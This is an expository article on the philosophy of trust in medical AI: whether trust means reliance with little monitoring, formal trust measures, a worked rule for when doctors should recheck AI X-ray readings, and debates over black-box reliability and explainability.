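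### Nguyen's unquestioning attitude

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen also defends trust in objects, but on different grounds. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, he argues that, besides trust in agents, there is a distinctive form of trust in which we stop questioning whether something can perform its function. A climber who trusts her rope stops worrying about its reliability. Someone who trusts an online calendar simply goes to the events it lists. Most accounts, according to Nguyen, presume that we can trust only agents. For instance, Jones, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, held that we can trust only things that have wills. She interpreted this broadly enough to include firms, government bodies and even artificial agents, but not machinery.

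Nguyen's account resembles simple trust, and *Caveat Usor*, a short philosophical paper on trust and vigilance towards AI, treats the two as similar approaches. However, a person can meet one definition without meeting the other, because Ferrario and colleagues define trust by what a person plans to find out and Nguyen defines it by what she has stopped asking herself. A doctor might accept an AI's reading and never look at the image again, but lie awake wondering whether the reading was right. She meets the definition of simple trust if she was willing to go without a check, but she is still questioning the AI. A climber whose club makes her inspect her rope each morning might do so without doubting it, so her attitude is unquestioning even though she monitors the rope.

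A doctor's conduct affects patients more directly than the doctor's state of mind, since worry will not correct a wrong reading unless it leads to a second look. But a doctor's attitude may affect what he or she notices. *Caveat Usor* therefore recommends combining trust with "epistemic vigilance", a readiness to suspend the unquestioning attitude when signs of malfunction appear. On this view, a doctor who trusts a system can be ready to respond to such signs but cannot actively search for them. Bob could stop rechecking X-rays and still pause when the system reports a healthy lung in a patient who is struggling to breathe. If he read every tenth image himself to look for faults, he would to that extent not trust the system.

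Vigilance is an attractive middle position for someone with little time, because it takes almost no effort until something looks wrong. But it depends on errors being noticeable, and many are not. A system may attach a high confidence score to a wrong reading, and Hanhart and Zohar point out that a doctor cannot tell from such a score whether the case lies outside the conditions in which the system was validated. Vigilance would help Bob with the breathless patient, but not with an early tumour in a patient who feels well.

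### Whether the definition begs the question

In his thesis, Hatherley makes two objections to the anti-monitoring account. The first responds to Ferrario and colleagues, who had accused him of begging the question against AI by holding it to the standard of trust between humans, which software was bound to fail. Hatherley replies that trust between humans is the right place to start, because it is the central example of trust and we understand other cases by comparing them with it.

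He supports this with prototype theory, which holds that people apply a concept by judging how close a case is to the concept's best examples. In a 1981 study, Linda Coleman and Paul Kay found that people classify lies this way. Deceiving a spouse to hide an affair is a typical lie, whereas doing so to hide plans for a surprise birthday party is a less typical one. Hatherley thinks trust has the same structure, with friends, partners and colleagues at the centre and animals, institutions and objects further out. He accepts that a concept can stretch to cover new cases, so starting from human trust does not exclude AI in advance. But he argues that relying on an AI has too little in common with the central examples, and that "reliance" already describes it well.

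He then makes the same charge against Ferrario and colleagues, saying that the only explicit reason they give for defining trust by low monitoring is that it supports their conclusion that people can trust AI.

Baier and Dasgupta connected trust with monitoring while discussing people, which weakens the charge that the connection was invented to make room for software. But Baier wrote that trust *involves* less monitoring, which allows it to involve good will as well. Defining trust as reliance with little monitoring keeps the first part of her view and drops good will. Ferrario and colleagues need a reason for dropping it, and they can't use the fact that machines lack good will, because whether machines are fit to be trusted is the question under dispute.

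Prototype theory does not settle the question in Hatherley's favour either, because how similar two cases are depends on which features we count. Brendan takes the tablets that Dr Smith prescribes without looking them up, is vulnerable if she is wrong, and feels confident that she is right. Much the same may be true of Bob when he accepts the system's reading. Bob's case is close to a central case of trust if we count these features, but far from one if we count good will and the possibility of betrayal. We would already need a view of what trust is to decide which features should weigh most.

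### The burglar who stops watching

Hatherley's second objection is a counterexample. Stan, the thief, relies on Jane to be out of her house on Monday. After watching her for a month, he decides he has seen enough and stops monitoring her movements. Hatherley argues that, under Ferrario and colleagues' definition, Stan now trusts Jane rather than merely relying on her. Hatherley finds this plainly false, since Stan has only become sure enough of his prediction to stop watching. Stan's attitude also fails the betrayal test, because if Jane stays home with a cold, he may be disappointed but can hardly feel betrayed.

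Stan's trust in Jane is paradigmatic, the most complete form in Ferrario and colleagues' model. He relies on her without watching, and he believes, on a month's evidence, that her regular habits are a good reason to do so. Ferrario and colleagues therefore cannot dismiss him as a marginal case of simple trust. Brendan, who has known Dr Smith for 15 years, would fall short of paradigmatic trust if he were anxious and read up on every drug.

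If reliance requires both parties to pursue the same goal, Stan does not rely on Jane, because she is not trying to help him burgle her house. But then Bob can rely on his software only if it has a goal too. Defenders of the account could say that its goal is whatever its makers built it to do, such as classifying X-rays. By that standard, though, a crowbar's goal is to force things open, so Stan would trust his crowbar. Nguyen might accept that, since he thinks a climber can trust her rope. However, sharing a goal in this sense would not bring back any of the relationship between Brendan and Dr Smith.

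Ferrario and colleagues could also accept that Stan trusts Jane. He could tell an accomplice that they can trust her to stay out until seven, and the accomplice would not find the word strange. People who hold a risk-assessment view of trust already accept such cases. But "trust" would then no longer describe what is special about Brendan's relationship with his doctor. Her concern for him and her duty to him would still matter, but we would have to describe them in other words. A patient told that her doctor trusts an AI system would learn only that he seldom checks it, which might not reassure her.

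A third possibility is that the word "trust" covers more than one thing. *Caveat Usor* calls trust a cluster concept, only some forms of which require motives or moral standing. *Keep Trusting*, a paper on the debate over trustworthy AI, proposes treating trust in AI and trust between people as separate notions with a common core. *Trust in Medical AI*, a study of diabetes apps, applies the same distinction to medicine. On such a view, Stan's attitude to Jane may be an undemanding kind of trust, but it lacks something that Brendan's attitude to Dr Smith has.

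This reply has two drawbacks. It doesn't refute Hatherley's main thesis, since he claimed only that AI cannot be the object of interpersonal trust. It also gives up one aim of the 2019 model, which was to explain trust between people and trust in AI in the same way. Those who favour two notions of trust must also say what the two have in common, and low monitoring is not the only candidate. *Trust in Medical AI* lists reliance, adherence to ethical principles, and risk or vulnerability, but not monitoring.

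Separating the notions still seems the best of the three replies. Bob can then ask whether he may leave the system unchecked, and Brendan can ask whether anyone cares what happens to him, without an answer to one question being taken as an answer to the other.

### When trust is negligence

The anti-monitoring account defines trust in a system without specifying when that trust is right. If we measure trust only by how little physicians check their systems, the naive physician trusts his as much as the trained one does, even though he may be negligent. Ferrario and Loi themselves call simple trust defective and regard it as unjustified from the doctor's own point of view, because she has no belief about the system that could support her conduct.

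Hanhart and Zohar accept this account. They argue that if trusting an algorithm means relying on it with less checking, then a course in "calibrated trust" teaches doctors an attitude that undermines the validation the course is supposed to secure. This conclusion is hasty, because trust that matches a system's quality can be low as well as high. A doctor who learned that a program performs badly on children, and began checking every reading of a child's X-ray, would have calibrated her trust by reducing it. Hanhart and Zohar are more convincing when they warn that evidence about a system as a whole does not show that its output is right for a particular patient. They would reserve the word "trust" for the developers, regulators and hospitals behind the system, who can answer for their failures, and speak only of "reliance" on a single output. But trust in those people and institutions is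 trust in something like Hatherley's sense, so Hanhart and Zohar end up using the word in two ways.

A doctor can also trust a system for practical reasons, such as the time and effort that checking it would take. Ferrario and colleagues call these reasons prudential, because they concern the well-being of whoever does the trusting, and distinguish them from reasons that concern the system's trustworthiness. For example, an ordinary user may trust an AI product because finding out more about it would mean studying computer science, and a police department may trust face-recognition software because doing so frees its staff for other work.

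Prudential reasons need particular care in medicine, because the doctor who saves time by not checking is not the person who suffers if the reading is wrong. If Bob skips the second look at an X-ray, he gets home earlier and his patient bears most of the risk. The time he saves can still count in favour of trust if he spends it on other patients who need it. Ferrario and colleagues say that an assessment of trustworthiness should include the probability of success, the benefit of success, the harm of failure, and the time and resources that checking takes. In Bob's case, most of the benefit and harm would fall on his patients.

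## When checking an output is worth its cost

A doctor deciding whether to look at an X-ray again has to weigh her time against the chance of catching a mistake. Researchers who define trust as reliance with little monitoring have put these quantities into formulas. They aimed to measure how much someone trusts, but working out how much someone should check requires many of the same quantities.

### Measuring trust by the effort it saves

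Taddeo, in *Modelling trust in artificial agents*, wrote her formula for programs that trade or exchange data with one another. Let x be the share of its resources, from 0 to 1, that a program spends on supervising another program or on doing the work itself. Its level of e-trust, y, is then

y = (1 − 2x)³

A program that spends none of its resources has an e-trust of 1. This falls to 0.125 if the program spends a quarter of them and to 0 if it spends half. Negative values mean distrust, which reaches −1 when the program spends everything. Taddeo uses a cube to allow for circumstances such as urgency, and she would use a higher odd power in friendlier settings, where programs don't need to be as alert.

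The general direction is plausible, since a hospital that double-reads every image presumably trusts its system less than one that double-reads a quarter of them. The exact values are harder to defend, because Taddeo does not explain why trust should turn into distrust at exactly half of one's resources, and y does not depend on how much harm a mistake would do. She does consider risk at an earlier stage, when a program decides whether another is trustworthy. The other program's past success rate must be high enough to make delegating safer than doing the task oneself. But once two systems have passed that test, equal supervision means equal e-trust, even if one sorts appointment letters and the other looks for tumours.

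### Adding what there is to gain and lose

Loi and colleagues include the gains and losses. They write p for the chance of success, but p will stand for the chance of an error further on, so r takes its place here:

S(m) = r(m) × G − (1 − r(m)) × L

Here m is the amount of money someone plans to spend on monitoring, and r(m) is the chance of success she expects if she spends that much. G is her gain if the other party succeeds, and L is her loss if it fails. S, which Loi and colleagues call the stakes, is therefore her expected net gain from relying on the other party, before subtracting the cost of monitoring. All of these are her own estimates and may be wrong. The gain need not be selfish, since a physician who cares about her patient gains when the patient recovers.

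Loi and colleagues then lay down two conditions for a measure of trust. If someone's view of the other party's reliability stays the same, more monitoring must mean less trust. If the monitoring stays the same, higher stakes must mean more trust. They derive a family of functions that meet both conditions, and the simplest to write down is

t = 1 / (1 + I(m))

where I(m) is the area under the curve 1/S between no monitoring and the planned amount m. The other members of the family differ in how fast trust falls as monitoring grows. Trust is 1 when there is no monitoring and approaches 0 as monitoring increases without limit. Because the area starts at zero, t also reflects how confident the person would have been with less monitoring than she planned.

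In their worked example, Claire is a chief executive whose employees are carrying out a project. She expects to gain $150,000 if it succeeds and lose $100,000 if it fails. She puts the chance of success at 60 percent without monitoring and 86 percent with the $65,000 of monitoring she plans. The stakes are then 0.86 × 150,000 − 0.14 × 100,000 = $115,000, and her trust comes to 0.55. Claire is confident that the project will succeed, but she trusts her employees only moderately because much of her confidence comes from watching them. Equating trust with confidence would therefore overstate her trust.

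But Claire can't tell from the figure of 0.55 whether she should monitor them. In this example, each dollar she spends on monitoring raises the stakes by exactly one dollar, so spending $65,000 raises the stakes from $50,000 to $115,000 and leaves her no better off after paying for it. She would do equally well spending any amount up to $100,000, at which point she is certain of success. As her spending rose from zero to $100,000, her trust would fall from 1 to 0.48.

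It can make sense to monitor an untrustworthy person very little. Loi and colleagues imagine a person who forgets or ignores every correction, so supervising him achieves almost nothing. One might still give him simple tasks and leave him alone. Similarly, a doctor may have no reason to recheck an AI reading if a second look would reveal nothing new, but skipping the check doesn't show that the AI is trustworthy.

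### Bob and his equally accurate colleagues

Ferrario thinks that people who rely on an AI want to follow it when it is right and not when it is wrong, which he calls appropriate reliance. He thinks they also want to do this without wasting time and effort, and want their reliance to result from what the system can actually do. In his account, trust measures how efficient appropriate reliance is.

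In Ferrario's story, Bob checks the system's outputs far more than his colleagues do, explaining that "you can never be too sure". By Ferrario's measure, Bob trusts the system less than they do, and his extra work makes him no more accurate than they are.

Ferrario argues for efficiency on the grounds that doctors' time and attention are scarce. Even an accurate AI can exhaust its users if each reading takes a lot of effort, and exhausted doctors cannot keep up the quality of their decisions. When Bob spends an hour confirming a correct reading, he does his patient no harm, but he has less time for other patients, and the second opinions he asks for take up his colleagues' time.

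Ferrario allows that some of this effort may be useful later. Bob learns from his custom interface how accurate the system is, and this may justify checking less in future. His checks are therefore worth the effort only if he eventually cuts them back. If hospital rules prevent him from doing so, his trust can still grow as he becomes more confident in the system.

In the story, Bob and his colleagues are assumed to be equally accurate, but a real hospital would have to find out whether they were. If Bob's extra work caught one infection a year that the others missed, deciding whether the work was worthwhile would mean weighing that infection against the extra hours. Ferrario also acknowledges that nobody has yet systematically tested this way of measuring trust.

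### A rule for a single output

The following rule is this reference's own illustration and does not come from the papers above. Suppose an output has a chance p of being wrong, and acting on a wrong output does harm L. A doctor who never checks can expect a harm of p × L per output. If a check catches an error with probability d, checking prevents p × d × L of that harm.

Checking also has two costs. It takes time, which we can call c. And the doctor will sometimes overturn an output that was right, for example by dismissing a correct report of pneumonia and sending the patient home. If she does this to a share f of the correct outputs, with harm M each time, the expected harm is (1 − p) × f × M. She should therefore check if

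p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·M

Suppose both kinds of mistake are equally bad, so L = M = 100. A check catches half the errors (d = 0.5), overturns one correct output in a hundred (f = 0.01) and costs a thousandth as much as a mistake (c = 0.1).

| | 2 percent of outputs wrong | 5 percent of outputs wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught per 1,000 outputs | 10 | 25 |
| Correct outputs overturned per 1,000 | 9.8 | 9.5 |
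| Harm prevented per output | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| Cost of checking per output | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| Better policy | Do not check | Check |

The two policies break even when about 2.2 percent of outputs are wrong. Most of the loss from checking comes from correct outputs that the doctor overturns, rather than from the time it takes. At an error rate of 2 percent, these overturned outputs account for 0.98 of the 1.08 lost. Even if checking took no time, it would do more harm than good at error rates below about 1.96 percent. The result is also sensitive to the doctor's skill, which has to be measured in experiments. If she caught only a fifth of the errors, checking would be worse than not checking even at an error rate of 5 percent, with a gain of 1.00 and a loss of 1.05.

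Medicine has long used similar reasoning about diagnostic tests. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, start from the physician's estimate of the chance that a patient has a disease. Below a first threshold, she should neither test nor treat. Above a second, higher threshold, she should treat without testing. The test is worth doing only between the two. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) proves a similar result for AI reasoning: the best policy is to accept some answers, reject others and run a resource-intensive check only on those in between. The rule above has a single threshold because it assumes that the doctor will act on any output she leaves unchecked. If an output is very probably wrong, she might do better to ignore it without checking.

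In *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, Mungan objects that threshold models treat a test's accuracy as fixed. Many tests give a score, and the best cut-off for a positive result depends on how likely the disease was before the test. Mungan shows that ignoring this leads to too little testing.

The objection applies to d and f as well. A doctor who knows that only 2 percent of outputs are wrong could decide to overrule the system only on clear evidence. If this lowered d to 0.4 and f to 0.002, checking would prevent 0.80 of harm at a cost of about 0.30, so it would become worthwhile. A hospital should therefore consider changing how its doctors check outputs before telling them to stop checking.

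*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a closely related model. In it, a worker who finds an error must redo the task, which takes further effort and may fail, so catching an error is worth less than the simple rule implies. The chance of finding an error rises with effort, but each extra minute adds less than the one before, so the worker must decide how hard to look as well as whether to look. However, the model has no counterpart to f, because its workers never overturn a correct output. Overturning correct outputs was the largest drawback of checking in the example above.

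### Someone has to know the error rate

A doctor can't tell from a single X-ray reading whether the system is wrong 2 percent or 5 percent of the time, yet she should check its readings at 5 percent but not at 2. She may therefore stop checking only if someone knows the system's error rate.

Underestimating p is also much worse than overestimating it. A hospital that checks when the error rate is 2 percent loses 0.08 per output, while one that doesn't check when the rate is 5 percent loses 1.45, about 18 times as much. So a hospital should still check if it thinks there is a 94 percent chance that the rate is 2 percent and a 6 percent chance that it is 5 percent.

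People normally learn p by checking. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) covers statistical tests that combine cheap AI scores with costly human review. When nobody knows how the AI's scores relate to the truth, it estimates this from a pilot in which humans assess the same items. A hospital could run a similar pilot before it allows doctors to stop checking, though it would also need a way to detect later changes in p.

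A doctor's own experience is a poor substitute for a pilot study. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 readings are wrong and she catches half of them. If she counts only the 20 errors she caught, which later tests confirmed, she will estimate an error rate of 2 percent and conclude that she can stop checking. At the true rate of 4 percent, checking is still worthwhile, by 2.00 to 1.06.

An accurate average error rate can still mislead a doctor about which outputs to check. Suppose a system is wrong on 2 percent of images overall, but on 1 percent of ordinary images and 11 percent of an unusual tenth, such as images of children. A doctor going by the average would check nothing. But checking each unusual image would prevent 5.50 of harm at a cost of 0.99, so she should check those and leave the rest, provided she can tell which images are unusual.

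How much checking reviewers can skip depends on whether the system gives a useful sign of doubt. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested language models on financial documents, aiming to leave no more than 1 percent of the output wrong after human review. When the models stated no confidence, reviewers had no basis for choosing what to skip, so they had to check everything. When the models cited sources and gave a confidence level, the share that needed review fell to 49 percent, and the remaining errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 configurations.

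This was a small study in another field. On one of its tasks, summarising long documents, stated confidence was hardly better than chance at separating correct outputs from incorrect ones. A hospital could not assume its own system's confidence scores were any more informative until it had compared them with confirmed diagnoses.

### Whose time, and whose risk

The rule adds up costs and harms regardless of who bears them. This matters in Huang and colleagues' model, where a worker and the institution that employs them value success, failure and effort differently, and the worker decides whether to check. A perfectly rational worker who knows the AI's error rate may therefore check less than the institution would want. A better AI can even make some workers in the model less valuable to the institution, because they respond by handing over more and overseeing less.

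The same can happen to Bob. Suppose that 3 percent of outputs are wrong. Counting lost time as a harm, checking prevents 1.50 of harm and causes 1.07, so it is worth doing. But suppose that Bob feels only a tenth of the harm to his patients, through worry or damage to his reputation, and all of the harm from lost time. For him, checking prevents 0.15 of harm and causes about 0.20, so he will skip it even if he is neither lazy nor overconfident. His patients can't rely on the hospital to correct this, because the institution in Huang and colleagues' model has its own interests and the model doesn't include patients.

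The value of c also depends on whether other patients need the clinician's time. In a crowded emergency department, a second look might delay treatment for someone having a stroke. If that raised c from 0.1 to 2, checking would no longer be worthwhile even at an error rate of 5 percent, because it would prevent 2.50 of harm and cost 2.95. This is the best form of the argument from scarce time, since checking would lower the risk to one patient but raise it for another.

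The argument that scarce time justifies fewer checks is weaker when the hospital has caused the scarcity. If a manager dismisses half of the radiologists, each remaining minute of radiologists' time becomes more valuable, which raises c and makes it look right to check less. The doctors may then be right to skip checks on a given afternoon, but this does not show that the manager was right to leave them so little time.

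### Harms without a common unit

To use the rule, someone has to express a missed cancer, a needless operation and two minutes of a doctor's time in the same unit. *The threshold model revisited* makes the related criticism that the original threshold model did not explicitly take the decision-maker's values into account, and reformulates the model to include them.

Patients' values can change whether checking is worthwhile. At an error rate of 2 percent, checking was narrowly not worthwhile, assuming the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. A patient who thought it only half as bad to have a correct output overturned would set M at 50. The cost of checking would then fall to 0.59, and she would want the second look. A patient who dreaded unnecessary surgery might not. A hospital that sets one policy for both is choosing between their values, even if it thinks it is only doing a calculation.

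One reply is that doctors already make such comparisons, since anyone who decides against a biopsy has in effect weighed its risks against those of a missed tumour. Writing the numbers down at least lets others object to them. But the rule needs a ratio, and a person may be able to choose between two outcomes without thinking that one is, say, 2.5 times as bad as the other.

A rough estimate of how bad it is to overturn a correct output, relative to acting on a wrong one, may be enough to decide whether to check. At an error rate of 5 percent, checking is worthwhile unless this ratio exceeds about 2.5, so people who disagree about its exact value could still agree to check. At 2 percent, the threshold falls to about 0.92. The same disagreement could then change the decision, and there would be more reason to ask patients what they want.

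### Whether an efficient policy can wrong a patient

Suppose a hospital tells its doctors to stop checking its system's outputs because only 1 percent are wrong, and a patient is then harmed by a misreading that a second look would have caught. She was unlucky, but it is hard to say that the hospital owed her the check. In the example, the expected harm is 1.00 for an unchecked patient and 1.49 for a checked one, because a doctor is more likely to spoil a correct output than to fix a wrong one. The policy therefore lowered her expected harm too, before anyone knew whose image the system would misread.

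At 2 percent, by contrast, an unchecked patient faces an expected harm of 2.00 and a checked patient 1.98, so the check would make each patient slightly safer. The only reason to skip it is that it takes a doctor's time. Skipping it therefore exposes patients to a tiny added risk to save time for others. Whether that is acceptable seems to depend on how the hospital uses the time. If patients each need a doctor urgently at some point, they all benefit from a policy that keeps doctors free. They would have much less reason to accept the policy if the hospital used the time to cut its wage bill.

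Someone whose own risk is far above average has a stronger complaint. If the system is wrong on 11 percent of children's images and the hospital stops all checks because the overall error rate is 2 percent, a child who is harmed has lost a check that was clearly worth making. The hospital has wronged the child if it knew about the difference or could easily have found out.

The same reasoning limits what a policy can permit at the bedside. When the system reports healthy lungs in Bob's breathless patient, the chance that it is wrong is much higher than 2 percent, so he should look again whatever the policy allows in the average case.

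## What can justify confidence in a system that is not checked

A hospital that wants its doctors to stop rechecking an AI system's X-ray readings needs good grounds for believing that the system is rarely wrong. The hospital might rely on the system's record if someone has compared thousands of its readings with confirmed diagnoses and found few errors. Some writers think a good record is enough, while others think doctors should also understand how the system works, or at least know why it gave a particular reading.

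They disagree because many of the most accurate systems are black boxes, meaning people can see the inputs and outputs but can't explain how they are connected. In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch contrast black boxes with older "expert systems", which engineers built by interviewing specialists and writing down their rules. The engineers could then retrace the steps behind any answer. In deep learning, a training algorithm adjusts the numerical weights inside a network until its outputs fit the examples. There may be millions of weights, and reading through them would not show Bob why the network called one lung healthy and another infected.

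### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London defends relying on a system's record by comparing black-box systems with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. They had good reason to prescribe both because they had evidence that the drugs helped.

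London thinks explanations have often misled medicine. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, until a series of trials showed this theory was false. He adds that clinicians' own judgement is partly a black box, since they often can't say exactly how they weighed a patient's age against other illnesses. In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, he also writes that clinicians routinely overestimate their ability to make predictions that statistical methods often make better. He calls a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models a "lethal prejudice".

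He does not think every good record justifies confidence. He would restrict each system to the tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate. Developers would have to test it on data from varied settings and compare it with ordinary care in trials, and audits would continue after hospitals began using it.

One of London's examples shows why a system's task matters. Rich Caruana and colleagues studied a network that predicted which patients with pneumonia would die. It ranked patients with asthma as lower risk, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept more of them alive. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model because it was transparent enough that they could correct how it treated asthma. London replies that the network was right about who was likely to die under standard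 care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who could do without intensive care.

London's reply is right, but the example also shows a weakness in relying on the record. Comparing the network's predictions with actual deaths would not have revealed the danger, because the network ranked asthma patients correctly by that test. Someone had to notice how the network ranked these patients and know enough medicine to find it odd.

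The comparison with drugs also has limits. Doctors who prescribe lithium regularly test the patient's blood, because the helpful dose is close to the poisonous one. So lithium's good record justifies prescribing it only with monitoring. A drug also stays the same from year to year, whereas a manufacturer may retrain its software and a hospital may replace its scanners.

### Computational reliabilism

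Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Someone with good eyesight is justified in believing that a bus is coming when she sees one, even if she knows nothing about how eyes work. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied this idea to computer simulations in 2018 and called the result computational reliabilism. Durán and Jongsma extended it to medical AI in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). In their example, a black-box program calculates doses of chemotherapy. Medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right if the program is reliable, even if nobody can say how it arrived at the figure.

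Their formal definition distinguishes reliability from luck. A system whose first results came from a reliable process is more likely to produce trustworthy results next than one whose first results came from an unreliable process that got lucky. A short run of successes is weak evidence of reliability. For example, a system that misreads one image in ten has about a 12 percent chance of reading 20 in a row correctly.

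Durán and Formanek therefore list four "reliability indicators". For Bob's chest X-ray system, they might work like this:

| Indicator | What it involves | Example for a chest X-ray system |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Comparing outputs with known solutions and with experimental data | Engineers run test images with known answers, then compare readings of real patients with laboratory tests for COVID-19 |
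| Robustness analysis | Finding out whether a result reflects the core of the model or an artefact | Engineers change the brightness or crop the edges of an image, and see whether the reading changes when the lungs look the same |
| History of successful and unsuccessful implementations | Drawing on what worked and failed when people designed, coded and ran such systems | The hospital asks how earlier versions and similar programs performed elsewhere, including any that hospitals withdrew |
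| Expert knowledge | Having specialists judge and approve the system | Radiologists review the diagnoses attached to the training images and decide for which patients the system is suitable |

Durán and Jongsma pay most attention to expert knowledge because medicine depends heavily on it. They also point out that a system's reliability can vary between institutions. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

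Durán and Pozzi regroup the indicators into technical performance, the scientific practice behind a system, and the debates through which a community comes to accept its outputs. They illustrate the debates with BenevolentAI, a drug-discovery system that identified baricitinib as a promising treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug might increase herpes infections in certain patients, and the team using the system then became more cautious about recommending it for those patients. In Bob's case, radiologists at different hospitals might publish the system's failures and argue about what caused them.

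Bob's hospital may be unable to gather much of this evidence. Cano Abadía and Goisauf (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, cite a study which found that radiology software with the CE mark, which products need for sale in the European Union, often lacked public documentation of its training data and limits on use. Durán and Pozzi warn of a "tyranny of the few", in which the few available indicators have too much influence on the verdict. They admit that nobody knows how many indicators would be enough.

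The theory's definition of reliability is also too weak to show that doctors may stop checking. Durán and Pozzi define a reliable algorithm as one that consistently gives outputs of scientific value "more often than not". A system that misread 40 percent of X-rays could meet that standard. Durán and Pozzi also imagine a generally reliable system that tells one patient with cancer that she is healthy. The system is still reliable by their definition, but they leave open whether doctors may keep relying on it. The indicators can help a hospital estimate how often such errors happen, but not decide what error rate is low enough.

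Durán and Jongsma don't claim that a justified belief is enough for a doctor to act on. Suppose an algorithm correctly reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. Some physicians would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Durán and Jongsma conclude that doctors should not follow even a reliable algorithm "blindly". But both groups accept the algorithm's estimate and disagree only about what to do next, so the example shows that doctors must think about treatment, not that they must recheck the estimate. Bob could likewise accept a reading of COVID-19 without looking at the X-ray again and still discuss treatment with the patient.

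### Understanding the system or its reasons

Other writers think a record is not enough. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would exclude black boxes from medicine, and Chan argues that physicians who use them would compromise proper patient care. A common response is to add a second program that explains the first. According to Durán and Pozzi, a program called LIME can show which of a patient's symptoms led a system to predict flu. It might list sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against.

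Durán and Jongsma object that this only moves the problem to LIME. A doctor who sees the list of symptoms has no more reason to believe that LIME has described the first program correctly than she had to believe the first program. If she needs a third program to explain LIME, she will need a fourth to explain the third. Durán and Pozzi add that even a correct explanation would not show that the output was right. A doctor may learn that a program classified a mole as melanoma because it was asymmetrical and more than 6 millimetres wide, but she still would not know whether the mole is cancerous.

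This regress is less of a threat than it seems, because one can test an explanation without explaining it. If LIME attributes a prediction to a headache, an engineer can delete the headache from the record and see whether the prediction changes. A program that passed many such tests would have the kind of track record that reliabilists accept as evidence elsewhere. Rudin prefers models that are simple enough for people to follow without a second program, and the regress doesn't affect those. Durán and Jongsma answer that insisting on such models may defeat the purpose of having AI.

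The *Journal of Medical Ethics* published several replies to Durán and Jongsma. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl, Phillips-Brown and colleagues (2021) agree that a doctor may be justified in believing that a patient has cancer without being justified in giving chemotherapy. But they think questions of fact and value are not always so easy to separate in medicine. Bob's system may illustrate this, since its developers, like those of a cancer detector, had to weigh missed cases against false alarms. Bob would then need to know how they did this before he could accept the reading as a plain fact.

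Durán and Jongsma write that transparency is not always necessary, but also that it is necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an algorithm is reliable. Ferrario and Loi point out that these claims are inconsistent, and think that a reliabilist should keep the first. That seems right, because a hospital can count a system's errors without knowing what caused them.

In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) answer London's charge of lethal prejudice. They point out in an earlier version of the paper that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate black box, and accuracy does no good if doctors ignore the output. This is a reason to build systems that doctors will use, but it doesn't show that those systems need less checking.

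The two sides have since moved somewhat closer. Durán and Pozzi still value transparency as an ideal, and they list unsolved problems for both computational reliabilism and its rival. In a 2025 review of the arguments, Blackman finds the case against black boxes compelling when the algorithm acts autonomously, but not for all medical AI that lacks explanations. This matters here because no clinician checks the outputs of an autonomous system. Someone who accepts Blackman's conclusion could let Bob consult a black box, but would hesitate to let it issue diagnoses by itself.

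### Beliefs that do not follow performance

A belief that a system is reliable can rest on good evidence and still not change when the system gets worse. Alon Jacovi and colleagues addressed this in 2021 with their account of warranted trust, which Ferrario and Loi adopt. In this account, trusting an AI means believing that it will meet a "contract", such as a stated level of accuracy. Trust is warranted if it is caused by the system's ability to meet the contract rather than by, for example, an attractive interface. In principle, researchers can test this by making a system less trustworthy and seeing whether users trust it less.

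Suppose Bob works at the hospital in the earlier example, where new X-ray machines double the system's error rate from 2 to 4 percent. He stopped checking readings after a careful local study found the lower rate. Nobody tells him about the rise, so he still believes the old figure. His belief was justified, and the system's accuracy caused it, through the study. But after the study, nothing connected his belief to the system's performance.

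Ferrario and Loi say that trust which is justified but not warranted is of little practical interest. They compare it with puzzle cases in philosophy in which someone has good evidence for a true belief but is right only by luck. It probably deserves more attention, because a system's performance can drift, and any doctor who relies on an old study could have this kind of trust.

When Bob stopped checking the system, he gave up one of the few ways a fall in its accuracy could have reduced his trust. To restore the link between accuracy and trust, the hospital would have to audit the system and tell him the results. A doctor who no longer checks a system can therefore have warranted trust in it only if someone else keeps monitoring it, and only for the kinds of error that they would detect and report.

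Even then, Bob's trust could be too high. Ferrario and Loi note that trust can respond to trustworthiness without being at the right level. If Bob checked one reading in a hundred before the audit and two in a hundred after it, his trust would have fallen as the account requires, but he might still be checking far too few.

### Why an explanation is not a reason to check less

People often claim that explanations foster trust in AI. Ferrario and Loi argue that if trust is reliance with little monitoring, an explanation would have to justify the doctor's belief that the system is reliable and, through that belief, lead her to check it less. They doubt that explanations do either.

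In one example, a dermatologist and an AI system disagree about whether a mark on a patient's skin is cancer. The system is more accurate on average than doctors with his experience, so he hesitates to overrule it. He then uses an explanation program that highlights the parts of the image that most influenced the AI. The highlighted parts are far from the mark, so he follows his own judgement. The explanation may have saved the patient from a wrong diagnosis, but it did so by helping the dermatologist monitor the system, not by giving him more reason to trust it.

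Developers can also use explanations to find faults before a hospital buys the system. Ferrario and Loi reply that the improved system must then pass ordinary tests of accuracy, and that the test results, rather than the explanations, justify relying on it. They would have more confidence in an unexplained system that had succeeded on many varied cases than in an explained one tested on little data.

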